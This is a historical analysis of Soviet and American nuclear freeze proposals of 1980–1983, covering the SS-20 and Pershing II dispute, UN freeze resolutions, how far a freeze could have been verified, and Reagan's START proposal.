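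If a limit of 120 was really available, it was the best freeze NATO could have had, because it would have held the SS-20 force to 360 warheads. By June 1982 the Americans counted 945. But Brezhnev was asking NATO to give up its plan in return for a promise in a speech, and nobody tested whether he would put the number in a treaty.

He also claimed that the Soviet Union had not added "even one missile, or one airplane" to its medium-range force in Europe in ten years. This was at least arguable as a count of launchers, because SS-20s were replacing older missiles. But it was badly misleading about warheads, because each SS-20 carried three and the missile it replaced had carried one.

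Foreign Minister Gromyko warned that there would be no talks if NATO went ahead. It did, and for six months the Soviet government said the decision had destroyed any basis for negotiation. On 1 July 1980, Brezhnev told the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, that he was ready to talk, though any agreement would take effect only after the United States ratified SALT II.

At the Communist Party congress on 23 February 1981, Brezhnev made a new offer that would bind both sides, a moratorium on new medium-range missiles in Europe that would begin when talks opened and last until the two sides signed a treaty. It would freeze the quality of the weapons as well as their number, cover the American nuclear aircraft already in the region, and require both sides to stop preparing to deploy more missiles. NATO rejected it in May. Visiting Bonn in November, Brezhnev added that if the Americans accepted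 the moratorium, he would also remove some missiles from the European part of the Soviet Union.

### The moratorium of March 1982

On 16 March 1982 Brezhnev announced that the Soviet Union would go ahead without an agreement. Neuer Weg (1982), the journal of the East German ruling party, printed his explanation that Soviet leaders wished to set a good example. The terms were:

- **What stopped:** deployment of medium-range nuclear weapons, including the replacement of SS-4s and SS-5s with SS-20s.
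- **Where:** only the European part of the Soviet Union, west of the Ural Mountains.
- **How long:** until the Geneva talks produced an agreement, or until the United States began "practical preparations" to deploy its missiles in Europe.
- **What else:** a reduction in the number of missiles during 1982, unless international relations got worse.

Brezhnev also warned that if NATO deployed its missiles, he would put American territory in an "analogous position."

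The White House replied the same day that the offer was "neither unilateral, nor a moratorium" (Reagan Library, 1982). Officials said the offer depended on NATO stopping its preparations, so it was not unilateral. They also said it would not be a moratorium because the Soviet Union could keep deploying SS-20s east of the Urals, where many would still be within range of Western Europe, and could move the rest back west of the Urals in a crisis.

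The complaint about the condition is the weaker of the two. Brezhnev did not ask for a signature, and Sloan notes that this was the first Soviet freeze proposal that did not demand a matching step from the West. Brezhnev also did not enforce his condition strictly. A West German official confirmed on 29 March that preparations for the American missiles were under way, and by mid-April the Italian press was reporting work on a cruise missile base at Comiso in Sicily. Yet Moscow kept the moratorium officially in force until the American missiles arrived in November 1983.

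The complaint about geography was sound. American officials counted 300 SS-20s in March 1982 and 315 in June, and in September NATO said the Soviets had finished three new bases since the announcement, bringing the total to 324. When Richard Burt made a similar charge at the end of June, the Soviet government denied putting any new missiles west of the Urals. Both accounts may have been largely true, because the Soviets were also building bases in Asia and had others half-finished in March. Brezhnev had partly conceded the point on 18 May, when he promised to stop building launch sites and to deploy no more missiles beyond the Urals that could reach Western Europe. By 1983 the usual Western count was 243 SS-20s facing Europe and roughly a hundred in Asia.

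Allied governments were cool to the offer, but not all were hostile. NZPA-Reuter's *West sees Soviet missile freeze as propaganda ploy* reported that a British official saw very little in it, while the West German government said its value depended on whether Moscow meant it as a turning point. An analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies thought it was partly propaganda and partly an attempt to hurry the Geneva talks. He said the Soviets were "desperately concerned that things may come apart."

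### The strategic freeze of May 1982

In the same speech of 18 May, nine days after Reagan announced his START proposal, Brezhnev proposed a strategic freeze. Neither side would increase its number of strategic weapons once the talks began, and modernization would be "limited to the utmost." On 2 July the Soviet negotiator in Geneva, Viktor Karpov, presented this as a draft joint statement. State Department officials summarized it in a cable to American embassies, now in the Reagan Library's *START (Strategic Arms Reduction Talks)* folder.

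By their account, the freeze would have covered ICBM and SLBM launchers, heavy bombers, and long-range cruise missiles launched from the ground or the sea. It would also have covered any other nuclear weapon that could hit the other country's territory from a third country or an aircraft carrier. Neither side could have developed, tested or deployed new kinds of strategic weapon. Each would have monitored the other with its own satellites and sensors, and the freeze would have lasted as long as the negotiations.

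The draft treated a weapon as strategic if it could reach the other side's homeland. American missiles in West Germany could reach the Soviet Union, so the freeze would have blocked them. SS-20s could not reach the United States, so the Soviet Union could have kept building them. The definition was defensible, since to the Soviets a warhead launched from Bavaria posed much the same threat as one launched from Montana. But under that definition, a freeze on strategic arms would have settled the European dispute entirely in Moscow's favor.

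The draft was also much looser than Forsberg's freeze. It counted launchers but did not directly limit warheads or throw-weight, the two measures by which Soviet ICBMs could most easily have grown. It did not define a "new kind" of weapon or specify how much modernization was allowed. This would have mattered within a few years, when Moscow insisted that the SS-25 was a modernized SS-13 and Washington called it a new missile.

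The American delegation told the Soviets that the proposal was unacceptable, mainly because it would preserve the Soviet advantage in large modern ICBMs. The charge that a freeze locks in disadvantage is stronger against this draft than against the American movement's proposal, because the draft would have stopped the main American programs and left the Soviet Union several ways to keep improving its forces. Opponents of the freeze seldom made this distinction in public. At first they could not easily have done so, because the Soviets hadn't published the draft and the State Department asked allied governments to keep it confidential.

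### Andropov's 162 missiles

Brezhnev died in November 1982, and on 21 December his successor, Yuri Andropov, made a more substantial offer at a ceremony for the sixtieth anniversary of the Soviet state. Andropov (1983) said in *Sixtieth Anniversary of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* that the Soviet Union would keep in Europe only as many missiles as Britain and France had, "and not a single one more." The text gives no number, but the British and French total was 162: 64 missiles on British submarines, 80 on French submarines and 18 in French silos.

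Andropov's offer would have cut Soviet missiles rather than frozen them. He said it would remove hundreds of missiles, including tens of SS-20s, which fits the Western count. By that count, going from 243 SS-20s to 162 would have meant withdrawing 81, along with all the older missiles in Europe. If Britain and France later reduced their forces, the Soviet Union would reduce its own by the same number. He also wanted equal numbers of medium-range nuclear aircraft on each side.

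This plan allowed no American intermediate-range missiles in Europe. The United States, Britain and France rejected it, partly because the Soviet Union could move the withdrawn SS-20s to Asia and bring them back in a crisis. In January 1983 Soviet officials told visiting members of Congress that they would consider destroying some of the withdrawn missiles. Andropov improved the offer several times in the following months, but he never accepted any of the American missiles. In May he agreed to count warheads as well as missiles. In August he promised to destroy all the missiles he withdrew. In October he offered to keep only about 140 SS-20s in Europe and to freeze the number in Asia once an agreement took effect.

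In July 1982 the heads of the two delegations, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately sketched a compromise. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe, with the American ones carrying 300 cruise missiles and the Soviet ones carrying SS-20s. The United States would deploy no Pershing IIs, and the Soviet Union could keep another 90 SS-20s in Asia. Both governments rejected the compromise.

### What each arrangement would have left

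The table uses the American count from June 1982 of 315 SS-20s and 280 older missiles. The Soviet figures include missiles in Asia, except in Andropov's row.

| Arrangement | Soviet missiles | Soviet warheads | American missiles and warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze in June 1982 | 595 | 1,225 | 0 |
| Freeze after NATO's full deployment, with Soviet forces unchanged | 595 | 1,225 | 572 |
| Nitze and Kvitsinsky's compromise | 165 | 495 | 300 |
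| Andropov's offer of December 1982 | 162 in Europe | up to 486 in Europe | 0 |
| Zero option | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A freeze at any time before the first NATO deployment would have left the Soviet Union with 1,225 warheads of this class and the United States with none. A freeze after NATO had completed its plan would have left the Soviet Union with a lead of about two to one. The timing claim therefore holds more clearly here than for strategic weapons, because the Soviet Union had nearly finished deploying in Europe before NATO started, while both sides already had large strategic forces and new missiles on the way.

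The comparison does not show whether the missing missiles mattered. The United States reserved some of its submarine missiles for the defense of Europe, and its strategic forces could already hit every target the new missiles would reach. But even counting the submarine missiles, the International Institute for Strategic Studies judged the balance "distinctly unfavorable to NATO."

The State Department also made an argument that did not depend on numbers. In an April 1982 pamphlet, now in the same Reagan Library folder, it wrote that a freeze would amount to a unilateral American decision to abandon a plan the allies had adopted together. This is a fair objection to an American president agreeing to a freeze without the allies' consent. It would have been weak if the allies had wanted a freeze too, and several were wavering. Belgium reviewed its decision every six months, the Dutch had made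 theirs conditional on SALT II and the Geneva talks, and in December 1982 the Danish parliament suspended its contribution to the cost of the bases.

NATO was also defending a missile, the Pershing II, that did not yet work. Its first full test, in July 1982, ended after seventeen seconds, and in December Congress refused to pay for production until the missile passed its tests. The first reported success came on 21 January 1983. A freeze on testing in 1982 would therefore have stopped the missile's development as well as its deployment in Germany.

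### Why Moscow said the sides were already equal

Soviet leaders denied that they were ahead in Europe. In his report to the 1981 congress, which the Marxists Internet Archive has in English, Brezhnev said there was "approximate parity" in both strategic and medium-range weapons, and that NATO meant to tilt the balance with its new missiles. The Soviet government supported him with published figures of 975 medium-range weapons on its side and 986 on NATO's.

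The Soviet count of 986 included every Western missile and aircraft that could carry a nuclear weapon 1,000 kilometers or more and was in Europe or meant for use there. About 720 were American aircraft, including F-111 bombers in Britain and planes on carriers, and about 260 were British and French missiles and bombers. These weapons could destroy Soviet cities, so planners in Moscow could not reasonably ignore them.

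But the Soviet counting rules favored the Soviet Union. Air & Space Forces Magazine points out that the Soviets wanted to include several hundred American F-4s, A-6s and A-7s while leaving out 2,700 of their own Su-17s, Su-24s and MiG-27s. The advantage grew when the Soviets turned the rules into limits. In January 1982 they proposed that each side cut to 600 medium-range weapons by 1985 and 300 by 1990, with British and French forces counted on the Western side. If Britain and France kept their 260 or so, the United States could have had about 40 in 1990, against 300 for the Soviet Union.

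Britain and France refused to let anyone bargain over their forces. President François Mitterrand said the Geneva talks were "none of our affair." The United States said it could not negotiate for them and would accept only equality between itself and the Soviet Union. Moscow answered that it faced more enemies. Sloan, no advocate for the Soviets, noted that they had three nuclear powers to worry about besides the United States, while the United States had only one. But if the Soviet Union had the right to match all its possible enemies combined, it could be stronger than each of them, and neither Washington nor Paris could accept that.

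The two sides had the same disagreement in the strategic talks. In October 1982 Karpov told his American counterpart, Edward Rowny, that the United States had tacitly accepted parity when Carter signed SALT II, and that parity must still exist because the Soviet Union had added no strategic systems after 1979. Rowny replied that the Senate had not ratified the treaty because it would have codified inequalities such as the 308 Soviet heavy missiles. Rowny's explanation is doubtful, since the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan also had a good deal to do with the Senate's failure to ratify. Karpov's argument was weak too, because he treated Carter's signature as proof of parity instead of comparing the forces.

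Moscow also objected to the Pershing II's speed. Soviet writers said it could strike from West Germany in less than five minutes, and American estimates were six to eight minutes, compared with half an hour for an ICBM. A hundred and eight warheads could not have destroyed the Soviet missile force, but they might have hit command posts before anyone could give an order. According to Sloan, the planned version could not reach Moscow, though a lighter payload might have extended its range. Rothenberg found only one Soviet commentator who asked whether the planned number of missiles was enough for a first strike. Rothenberg concluded that Moscow's larger fear was that hundreds more missiles, especially cruise missiles, would follow.

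This complaint was about danger and does not depend on who had more missiles. It resembles Forsberg's case against the MX and is the most convincing part of the Soviet position. Nitze evidently thought it worth a concession, since his compromise gave up the Pershing II. But it does not justify a freeze that left all the SS-20s in place, because banning the Pershing II alone would have addressed it.

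### The votes at the United Nations

In June 1982 Soviet officials tried to link their position to the freeze movement's. Brezhnev (1982), in *Message from L.I. Brezhnev*, told the General Assembly's special session on disarmament that a mutual freeze of nuclear arsenals was "close to the Soviet point of view," and pledged that the Soviet Union would not use nuclear weapons first. Two weeks later, Karpov presented the much narrower draft in Geneva.

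The General Assembly passed two freeze resolutions on 13 December 1982. India's resolution asked all the nuclear powers to stop producing nuclear weapons and the material for them, and passed by 122 to 16, with 6 abstentions. The other, led by Mexico and Sweden, passed by 119 to 17, with 5 abstentions. It was the closest any international body came to Forsberg's proposal, because it asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying both nuclear weapons and their delivery vehicles. The freeze would have lasted an initial five years, and the two countries would have verified it with the methods agreed in the SALT treaties and those agreed in principle in test-ban talks.

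The Soviet Union voted for both resolutions, and the United States and most of its allies voted against. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and most of the governments that voted in favor had no missiles at stake. For NATO, even a five-year freeze would have kept the American missiles out of Europe until the end of 1987, and probably longer, because the Pershing II could not have finished its tests.

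In June 1983 the Soviet government asked the other four nuclear powers to join a general freeze, with the United States and the Soviet Union going first, and in October it submitted a resolution to the same effect at the United Nations. This version was far broader than Karpov's draft. It would have ended the buildup of all nuclear weapons and delivery systems, the deployment of new types, all nuclear tests, tests of new delivery systems and the production of nuclear material for weapons. It would also have covered the SS-20, which the 1982 draft had left alone. But by then the Soviet Union had about 360 SS-20s, and the first American missiles were weeks from arriving. The General Assembly adopted the resolution in December, over American opposition, after those missiles had arrived.

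### Did Moscow manipulate the peace movements?

Soviet leaders certainly tried to use public pressure in the West. Rothenberg traces their confidence in it to the neutron bomb, a warhead that kills mainly with radiation. They ran a large propaganda campaign against the bomb in 1977, and when Carter put off production in April 1978, they concluded that such pressure could stop a weapon. They used the same methods against the NATO missiles. Brezhnev sent letters to NATO governments, officials toured Western Europe, and state publishers issued a pamphlet called *The Threat to Europe*. Late in 1981 the Soviet press also began to write hopefully about an American peace movement, and Rothenberg thought its writers obviously had Vietnam in mind.

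His evidence is mostly Soviet publications and public acts, which are good evidence of what Moscow wanted but not of what it achieved. Sloan gave the Soviets little credit for the European protests and pointed instead to the failure of SALT II, the invasion of Afghanistan, cuts in social spending, and Reagan's remark in October 1981 that a nuclear war might stay limited to Europe.

Reagan saw more Soviet influence in the antinuclear movement. In December 1981 he said in a television interview that the European demonstrations were "bought and paid for by the Soviet Union." In October 1982, a month before the freeze ballots, he told a veterans' audience in Ohio that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the sincere supporters of a freeze. At a news conference in November he said there was plenty of evidence of foreign agents, and one of his sources was an article in Reader's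 Digest.

The House Intelligence Committee heard CIA and FBI witnesses in July 1982. When it published the hearings in December, its chairman, Edward Boland, said they contained no evidence that the Soviets directed or manipulated the American freeze movement. In March 1983 the FBI released a report, which found that the Soviets were trying to influence the movement, partly through the American Communist Party and the U.S. Peace Council, an affiliate of a Soviet-backed international body. The FBI did not believe that they dominated or controlled the movement. It had no reason to go easy on either the Soviets or the protesters, so its conclusion is fairly strong evidence.

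The timing also counts against Reagan's version. Forsberg published her Call in April 1980, when the Soviet government was refusing even to discuss missiles in Europe, and her freeze would have stopped the SS-20. The Soviet government praised the American campaign but did not allow one like it at home. In June 1982 a few Soviet citizens founded an independent peace group in Moscow, the Group to Establish Trust between the USSR and the USA. Within about two months the authorities confined one of its founders, the artist Sergei Batovrin, in a psychiatric hospital.

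## Could a freeze on testing, production and deployment have been verified?

Because of Soviet secrecy, the Reagan administration could object to a freeze no matter which side was ahead. In April 1982 the State Department said that a comprehensive freeze contained "important elements that cannot be verified." It warned that the United States would comply fully, but nobody could be sure that the Soviet Union was doing the same, as Feinsilber reported in *Former CIA Chief Supports Arms Freeze* (1982). If that was right, even a freeze signed at parity could leave the United States behind. A critic in *Freeze verification* objected that officials had not said which elements they meant, or whether hidden work on them would threaten American security.

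Specialists distinguish monitoring, which is collecting evidence about what the other side is doing, from verification, which is judging from that evidence whether it is keeping its word and how much any cheating would matter. Supporters of the freeze wanted to apply the standard of "adequate" verification that Carter's officials had used for SALT II. A treaty met that standard if the United States could detect any violation large enough to affect the military balance in time to respond. The National Academies noted that the Reagan administration demanded more, so the administration and freeze supporters could agree about the satellite evidence and still disagree about whether a freeze was verifiable.

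### What the United States could see from outside

National technical means are the satellites, radars and other sensors that a state uses to check compliance from outside the other state's territory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Verification of a Freeze* (1982) lists the American ones. Some satellites photographed the ground, and others detected the heat of rocket launches. Listening posts in Turkey, Norway and western China picked up telemetry, the radio data that a test missile sends back to its engineers. Large radars in Alaska and on a ship tracked Soviet test warheads as they came down.

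These systems were most useful together. Photographs might show technicians preparing a missile for launch, a listening satellite would record its telemetry, and the radar ship would follow the warheads into the Pacific.

SALT was designed around what these sensors could do, which included counting silos. The Congressional Research Service (1982) stressed that the SALT II limits applied to launchers, not missiles, so a spare missile in a warehouse didn't count. The negotiators agreed that if either side had tested a type of missile with ten warheads, every missile of that type would count as carrying ten, even if some carried one. Analysts could then work out the number of warheads by observing flight tests and silos.

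A comprehensive freeze would have gone well beyond this, into factories and laboratories.

### Deployment

The ban on deployment would have been the easiest of the three to verify. New silos, submarines and bomber bases are big and come with roads, fences, guards and training exercises. Lowenthal and Freedman expected national technical means to be enough to verify most of it.

Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, told Congress in 1979 that counting mobile missiles was more difficult than counting silos but "a manageable task." To hide a force large enough to matter, the Soviet Union would have had to conceal the launchers, factories, supply system and crew training. It could have done without central support bases, but its missiles would then have been less useful. The Federation of American Scientists also pointed out that the Reagan administration kept publishing exact counts of SS-20s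 and was sure enough of them to accuse the Soviets of breaking Brezhnev's moratorium.

Spare missiles were a worse problem. The SS-17 and SS-18 were "cold launched," meaning that their engines lit only after the missile had left the silo, so the silo could be used again. Experts disagreed about how long reloading would take. Satellite photographs don't show how many missiles are in a warehouse, so a freeze would have started with an unknown number on each side. These spares had doubtful military value, because crews would have had to load them in the middle of a nuclear war, in silos whose positions the Americans knew. They would have been more useful to a government that planned to leave the treaty and had secretly built extra launchers.

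Small weapons that could carry either nuclear or conventional warheads were probably the hardest to verify. A nuclear sea-launched cruise missile looks much like a conventional one, and fighters posed the same problem. The Federation of American Scientists suggested allowing nuclear cruise missiles only on ships that already had a nuclear role. Its *Reagan Administration Confronts the Freeze and a Rising Popular Consciousness* (1982) added that only the United States was then ready to deploy small cruise missiles of this kind, and that Soviet officials could learn a good deal about them because American society was open. But even analysts who had thought SALT verifiable doubted that anyone could check a freeze on fighters. The SALT negotiators had struggled just to define a heavy bomber.

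### Testing

A full missile test is hard to hide because the missile has to fly thousands of kilometers. The Federation estimated that a new design or a major modification needed 20 to 30 firings. A country might disguise one of these as a space launch, but it could hardly disguise the whole series.

Engineers can also test parts of a missile, such as a motor or a guidance unit, inside a building. Lowenthal and Freedman called this a serious problem for monitors but added that component tests give much less confidence in a weapon than flight tests do. A country would therefore gain little from secret component tests alone. Small improvements to existing missiles were more worrying, because the freeze allowed repairs and an engineer could fit a better part during routine maintenance. Without flight tests, though, the engineer couldn't be sure how much the part had improved accuracy.

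Verifying a ban on underground nuclear tests depended on how small an explosion seismologists could identify. Lynn Sykes, a Columbia University seismologist, gave figures at a 1983 hearing printed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Going Beyond a Minimal Freeze* (1983). The cavity column assumes that the cheating country muffles the explosion by setting it off in a huge underground hole.

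| Seismic stations | Hard rock | Soft rock | In a cavity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the Soviet Union only | 1 kiloton | 2 kilotons | 10 kilotons |
| With 15 more stations inside it | well below 1 kiloton | below 1 kiloton | 1 kiloton |

Sykes thought that in 1963, when the dispute over the number of inspections helped to prevent a complete test ban, the smallest test seismologists could identify was about 20 kilotons, somewhat larger than the Hiroshima bomb at about 15. By his estimate, that limit had fallen by a factor of about twenty in twenty years, though he admitted that some tests would always be too small to identify.

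Even with good instruments, people disagreed about whether the Soviets were complying with an existing limit. Both governments had promised in 1974 to test nothing above 150 kilotons, and some American officials believed that the Soviets were exceeding it. Sykes thought these officials were misreading the data. The young, hot rock under the Nevada test site absorbs more seismic energy than the older rock under the Soviet sites, so a Soviet test looks bigger than an American one of the same size. He found no evidence of repeated cheating. He also put the uncertainty in yield estimates at about 50 kilotons, so scientists could not distinguish a reading of 151 from one of 149.

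### Production

Production was the hardest part of a freeze to verify, although American agencies knew a lot about Soviet factories. In 1981 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it had identified 134 major final assembly plants for Soviet weapons and more than 3,500 installations that supplied them. The Federation concluded that the United States could verify the closing of the main missile assembly plants, because the traffic of trucks, trains and workers would reveal any plant that was still operating.

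Critics replied that watching the known plants didn't rule out an unknown one. The problem was worst for warheads, which are small and don't need a large factory. Steven Baker, an arms control specialist at the University of Texas, told the Texas Observer that a secret stockpile of new warheads would be "a loophole big enough to drive a nuclear war through." The administration said it would have very low confidence in a ban on making warheads, even with highly intrusive inspection. The Federation answered that the Soviets would need at least two or three years to build secret copies of their warhead plants, during which negotiators could agree on permanent safeguards. This left open how anyone would find the copies.

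Supporters had a stronger case on fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that warheads need. Anthony Fainberg, a physicist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, went through the ways of making it at the 1983 hearing:

- **Production reactors** give off so much heat that satellites can tell whether they are running.
- **Civilian reactors** of the kind the Soviet Union could refuel while they ran were a harder case. Making weapons plutonium in them takes about twenty times as much fuel as normal operation, and inspectors would notice that.
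- **Gaseous diffusion plants**, then the main way of enriching uranium, were too large and used too much power to hide.
- **Centrifuge plants** were about ten times smaller. Fainberg doubted that one could run for years undetected, but he wanted more study.
- **Laser enrichment**, still experimental, might become very hard to find. He suggested monitoring uranium mines instead.

Frank von Hippel, a physicist who chaired the Federation, called a halt to this production a loose limit on the number of warheads that would matter over a decade or so. He estimated that the United States had about 80 tons of plutonium and 500 tons of highly enriched uranium, some of it outside weapons. A country could also melt down old bombs and make more warheads from the same material. When Jeremy Stone, the Federation's director, asked whether the Soviets could gain 10 percent more warheads this way, von Hippel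 agreed that they could.

William Hyland, a former government official on the panel, said that working out the safeguards might take a year, during which each country could make material for about 1,000 more warheads and would have a reason to hurry. Stone thought this was a good argument for declaring a rough moratorium first and negotiating the verification afterward.

### Is a total ban easier to check than a partial one?

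Forsberg had argued that under a complete halt any production would be a violation. Christopher Paine, who worked on the freeze for the Federation, added that the bans would reinforce one another. To gain anything, he argued, a cheating country would have to make the material, build the warhead, and build, test and deploy a missile, and each step could expose the cheating.

In Fainberg's rough calculation, if the United States had a 95 percent chance of detecting secret deployment and the same chance of detecting secret production of fissile material, a cheater who had to do both would have a 1 in 400 chance of escaping detection (5 percent times 5 percent). This holds only if the two chances are independent and the cheater needs both steps. A country that reworked old bombs could skip producing fissile material, which would raise its chance of escape to 1 in 20.

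The freeze was also less complete than supporters assumed in this argument. Forsberg allowed like-for-like replacement, so some missile factories would have stayed open and inspectors would have had to check what they made. Paine's own draft allowed more exceptions, with a possible quota of reliability tests, a plant to maintain warheads, and one new bomber for each side if the negotiators insisted. Hyland asked him why he still called it a freeze. Each exception brings back the counting and definitions that a total ban is meant to avoid. The supporters' argument is therefore strongest for fissile material, where the exceptions were few and small, and weakest for missiles and aircraft.

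Paine had a better argument for including bans that were hard to check. Without a treaty, the Soviet Union could make as many warheads as it liked, so even a ban it could partly evade would reduce the number. This is true, but the United States would have had to stop its own production in return. Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on how many warheads the Soviets could have hidden and what they could have done with them.

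### How much would hidden warheads have mattered?

Suppose each side has 10,000 strategic warheads, slightly more than either had in 1982, and the Soviet Union secretly makes more for five years. Fainberg's rough figure of 5 kilograms of plutonium per warhead can be used to estimate how much plutonium this would require.

| Hidden warheads a year | Plutonium needed a year | Hidden warheads after five years | Addition to 10,000 |
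|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 tons | 100 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.5 tons | 500 | 5% |
| 400 | 2 tons | 2,000 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 5 tons | 5,000 | 50% |

The production rate in the bottom row roughly equals what von Hippel thought each country could produce openly, so hiding it would require a second, secret nuclear weapons industry. Secret production of a hundred warheads a year is more plausible. At that rate, the Soviets would end up with 10,500 warheads to the Americans' 10,000, and would need fifty extra ten-warhead missiles to carry the new ones.

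If the Soviet Union already planned to fire two warheads at each American silo, it could have cheated on a freeze by building 500 more and firing a third at 500 of the silos. With the accuracy recorded in the Soviet documents that Podvig published, this would have destroyed about 70 more silos, holding roughly 150 warheads. The United States expected about 6,000 warheads to survive an attack if it had some warning. The Soviet Union also already had enough accurate warheads to send three to each silo without cheating.

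William Colby, who had directed the CIA under Nixon and Ford, reached the same conclusion without calculations and endorsed a freeze in June 1982. He thought the Soviets could conceivably go into "one of those salt mines" and produce something unseen, but not on a strategically significant scale. The Baltimore Sun's *Ex-CIA chief favors nuclear arms freeze* (1982) quotes him as saying that the benefit was "well worth that minimal chance of violation." He also argued that a treaty would make spying easier, because Moscow would owe the Americans an explanation for a suspicious building instead of being able to tell them it was none of their business, and any Soviet official who knew of the cheating might tell the West.

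The chance of getting caught also grows over time. If American intelligence had a 20 percent chance of discovering the program each year, it would have a 67 percent chance of discovering it within five years. At 40 percent a year, the chance would be 92 percent. Brown thought a somewhat less than even chance of detection would be enough to deter a Soviet planner, who would be risking the whole treaty and a renewed American buildup. The five-year figures are too high if a plant hidden well enough to escape notice in its first year is likely to escape in its fifth as well.

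Opponents worried more about surprise than about total numbers. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* warned that the Soviets might unveil new forces during a crisis, when the United States would have no time to respond. Stone agreed with Fainberg that an increase of less than 50 percent would hardly affect the strategic balance, but told him that senators would never tolerate thousands of extra Soviet warheads.

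The example also depends on the size of the frozen arsenals. If both sides had later cut to 1,000 warheads, 500 hidden ones would have given the cheating side a 50 percent advantage. Cheating on that scale would have mattered less under the freeze because so many weapons would have remained, but the reductions that were supposed to follow would have needed much better verification.

### Inspectors on Soviet soil

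Nearly everyone agreed that a production ban would need some on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union had refused in 1964 unless it came with actual disarmament. Its position later softened. In a 1970s treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, it accepted detailed rules for foreign observers. During the test-ban talks of 1977 to 1980, it agreed to tamper-proof seismic stations on its territory and, in principle, to inspections after a suspicious event. It had also volunteered some civilian reactors for inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

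The Soviet freeze proposal of October 1983 relied on national technical means and a standing US-Soviet commission rather than inspectors in missile plants. It allowed for further cooperative measures "if necessary." The Texas Observer reported that a Soviet embassy official indicated Moscow would accept inspections under a comprehensive agreement, but the remark was not a binding commitment. In December 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, wrote to Reagan that American inspectors could come to resolve doubts about nuclear tests if the United States joined his moratorium on testing. According to Time, the offer was deliberately vague.

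The American government wasn't eager for inspection at home either. Eugene Rostow, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency until January 1983, expressed interest in "cooperative measures" for Reagan's START proposal. But when those talks broke off late in 1983, the administration had still not agreed internally on how to verify its own plan, which would have been easier to check than a freeze. A study published by SIPRI, the Stockholm institute where Forsberg once worked, suggested a reason for such delays. According to the study, officials who disliked a proposed ban on anti-satellite weapons had called it unverifiable when they really objected to the ban itself. Some opponents of the freeze may well have done the same, since they would have opposed it even with perfect verification, but that doesn't show they were wrong about verification at warhead factories.

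### What later practice showed

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic instruments near each other's nuclear test sites. By July American scientists were recording in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometers of the main Soviet test site. They recorded no Soviet tests there, because the Soviet Union was observing its moratorium at first and, after it resumed testing in 1987, had the instruments switched off during its tests. But the scientists showed that Americans could work in a closed military region, and their data confirmed that the rock there carried seismic waves well, as Sykes had argued. The CIA had already lowered its estimates of Soviet test sizes in 1986. In 1988 each government measured one of the other's nuclear tests at the test site.

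Factory monitoring began the same year under the INF Treaty, which banned the SS-20 and the American missiles in Europe. Up to thirty American inspectors lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and watched its gates around the clock. They were there because the plant still assembled the SS-25, whose first stage closely resembled the SS-20's. They could measure any vehicle large enough to carry the banned missile, X-ray the canisters and open a few each year. At former SS-20 bases, inspectors used neutron detectors to confirm that a canister held a missile with one warhead rather than three. Soviet inspectors watched a rocket plant in Utah under the same rules.

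The 1987 INF Treaty disproved the claim that Moscow would never accept on-site inspection, though Gorbachev accepted it in a treaty that destroyed missiles, and the Soviets had long held that inspection should accompany disarmament. The negotiations also showed that the Americans had limits of their own. Their negotiators had demanded the right to inspect any suspect site at short notice, but dropped the demand in 1987, after the Soviets had accepted the idea. American intelligence agencies and contractors didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own buildings.

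The treaty also showed that inspectors could watch one factory closely without knowing what was already in storage elsewhere. The Soviet Union declared 650 SS-20s, 405 deployed and 245 not. The deployed figure was close to American estimates, but US agencies had disagreed by hundreds about the total. In 1990 Washington learned that, before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union had given dozens of SS-23s, another banned missile, to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, and had never disclosed them.

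The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons also tested Colby's hope that an insider would talk. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly built a large program to make such weapons. A senior scientist revealed the program's extent after defecting to Britain in 1989, about fifteen years after it began. Biological laboratories are easier to disguise than reactors, so a nuclear program of that size would probably have come to light sooner. Still, Soviet leaders' willingness to break a treaty on a large scale weakens the Federation's argument that fear of exposure would deter them.

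The critics' best evidence came in 1993, when Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, said that the Soviet stockpile had peaked at 45,000 warheads in 1986, about 12,000 more than Western analysts had estimated. The Soviets had made the extra warheads legally, over decades, in an industry that American satellites watched constantly, so the critics were right that nobody could count warhead production from space. But the figure also supports Colby, because the extra 12,000 warheads had not given the Soviet Union a usable advantage, and a secret program under a freeze would probably have produced far fewer.

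## Would reductions first, or a build-down, have avoided the problem?

Opponents of the freeze proposed two alternatives. Under reductions first, both countries would cut to equal levels and then freeze, so the freeze could not preserve either side's lead. Under a build-down, both could keep replacing their weapons, but each would have to retire more old warheads than it added.

### Cutting to equal levels before freezing

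Senator Henry Jackson, who sponsored the reduce-first resolution with John Warner, based his argument on the missiles in Europe. "If you freeze first, Western Europe is left naked," he said, according to Time. Suppose one country has 1,000 missiles and the other 1,400. If both cut to 800 and then freeze, the 400-missile lead is gone before the freeze begins.

Reductions to equal levels would remove the Soviet lead that a freeze was said to preserve, provided the two sides agree on what to count. But the country that is ahead must agree to scrap 600 missiles while its rival scraps 200. In 1982 Moscow's main reason to agree was the prospect of new American weapons. Reducing first therefore depended on the administration's claim that this prospect would give Moscow enough incentive to accept unequal cuts, and if that claim was wrong there would be neither cuts nor a freeze.

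Reagan put forward his version, the START proposal, in a speech at Eureka College in Illinois on 9 May 1982. In a first phase, each side would cut to about 5,000 ballistic missile warheads on no more than 850 missiles, with at most 2,500 of the warheads on ICBMs. In a second phase, the two would equalize missile throw-weight at or below the American level. Wrenn (1982), in *Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START)*, a brief for Congress, listed what each side would have to give up:

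| | Limit | United States gives up | Soviet Union gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile warheads | 5,000 | 2,452 | 2,400 |
| Warheads on ICBMs | 2,500 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Ballistic missiles | 850 | 746 | 1,498 |
| Missile throw-weight (second phase) | about 4 million pounds | 0 | about 7 million pounds |

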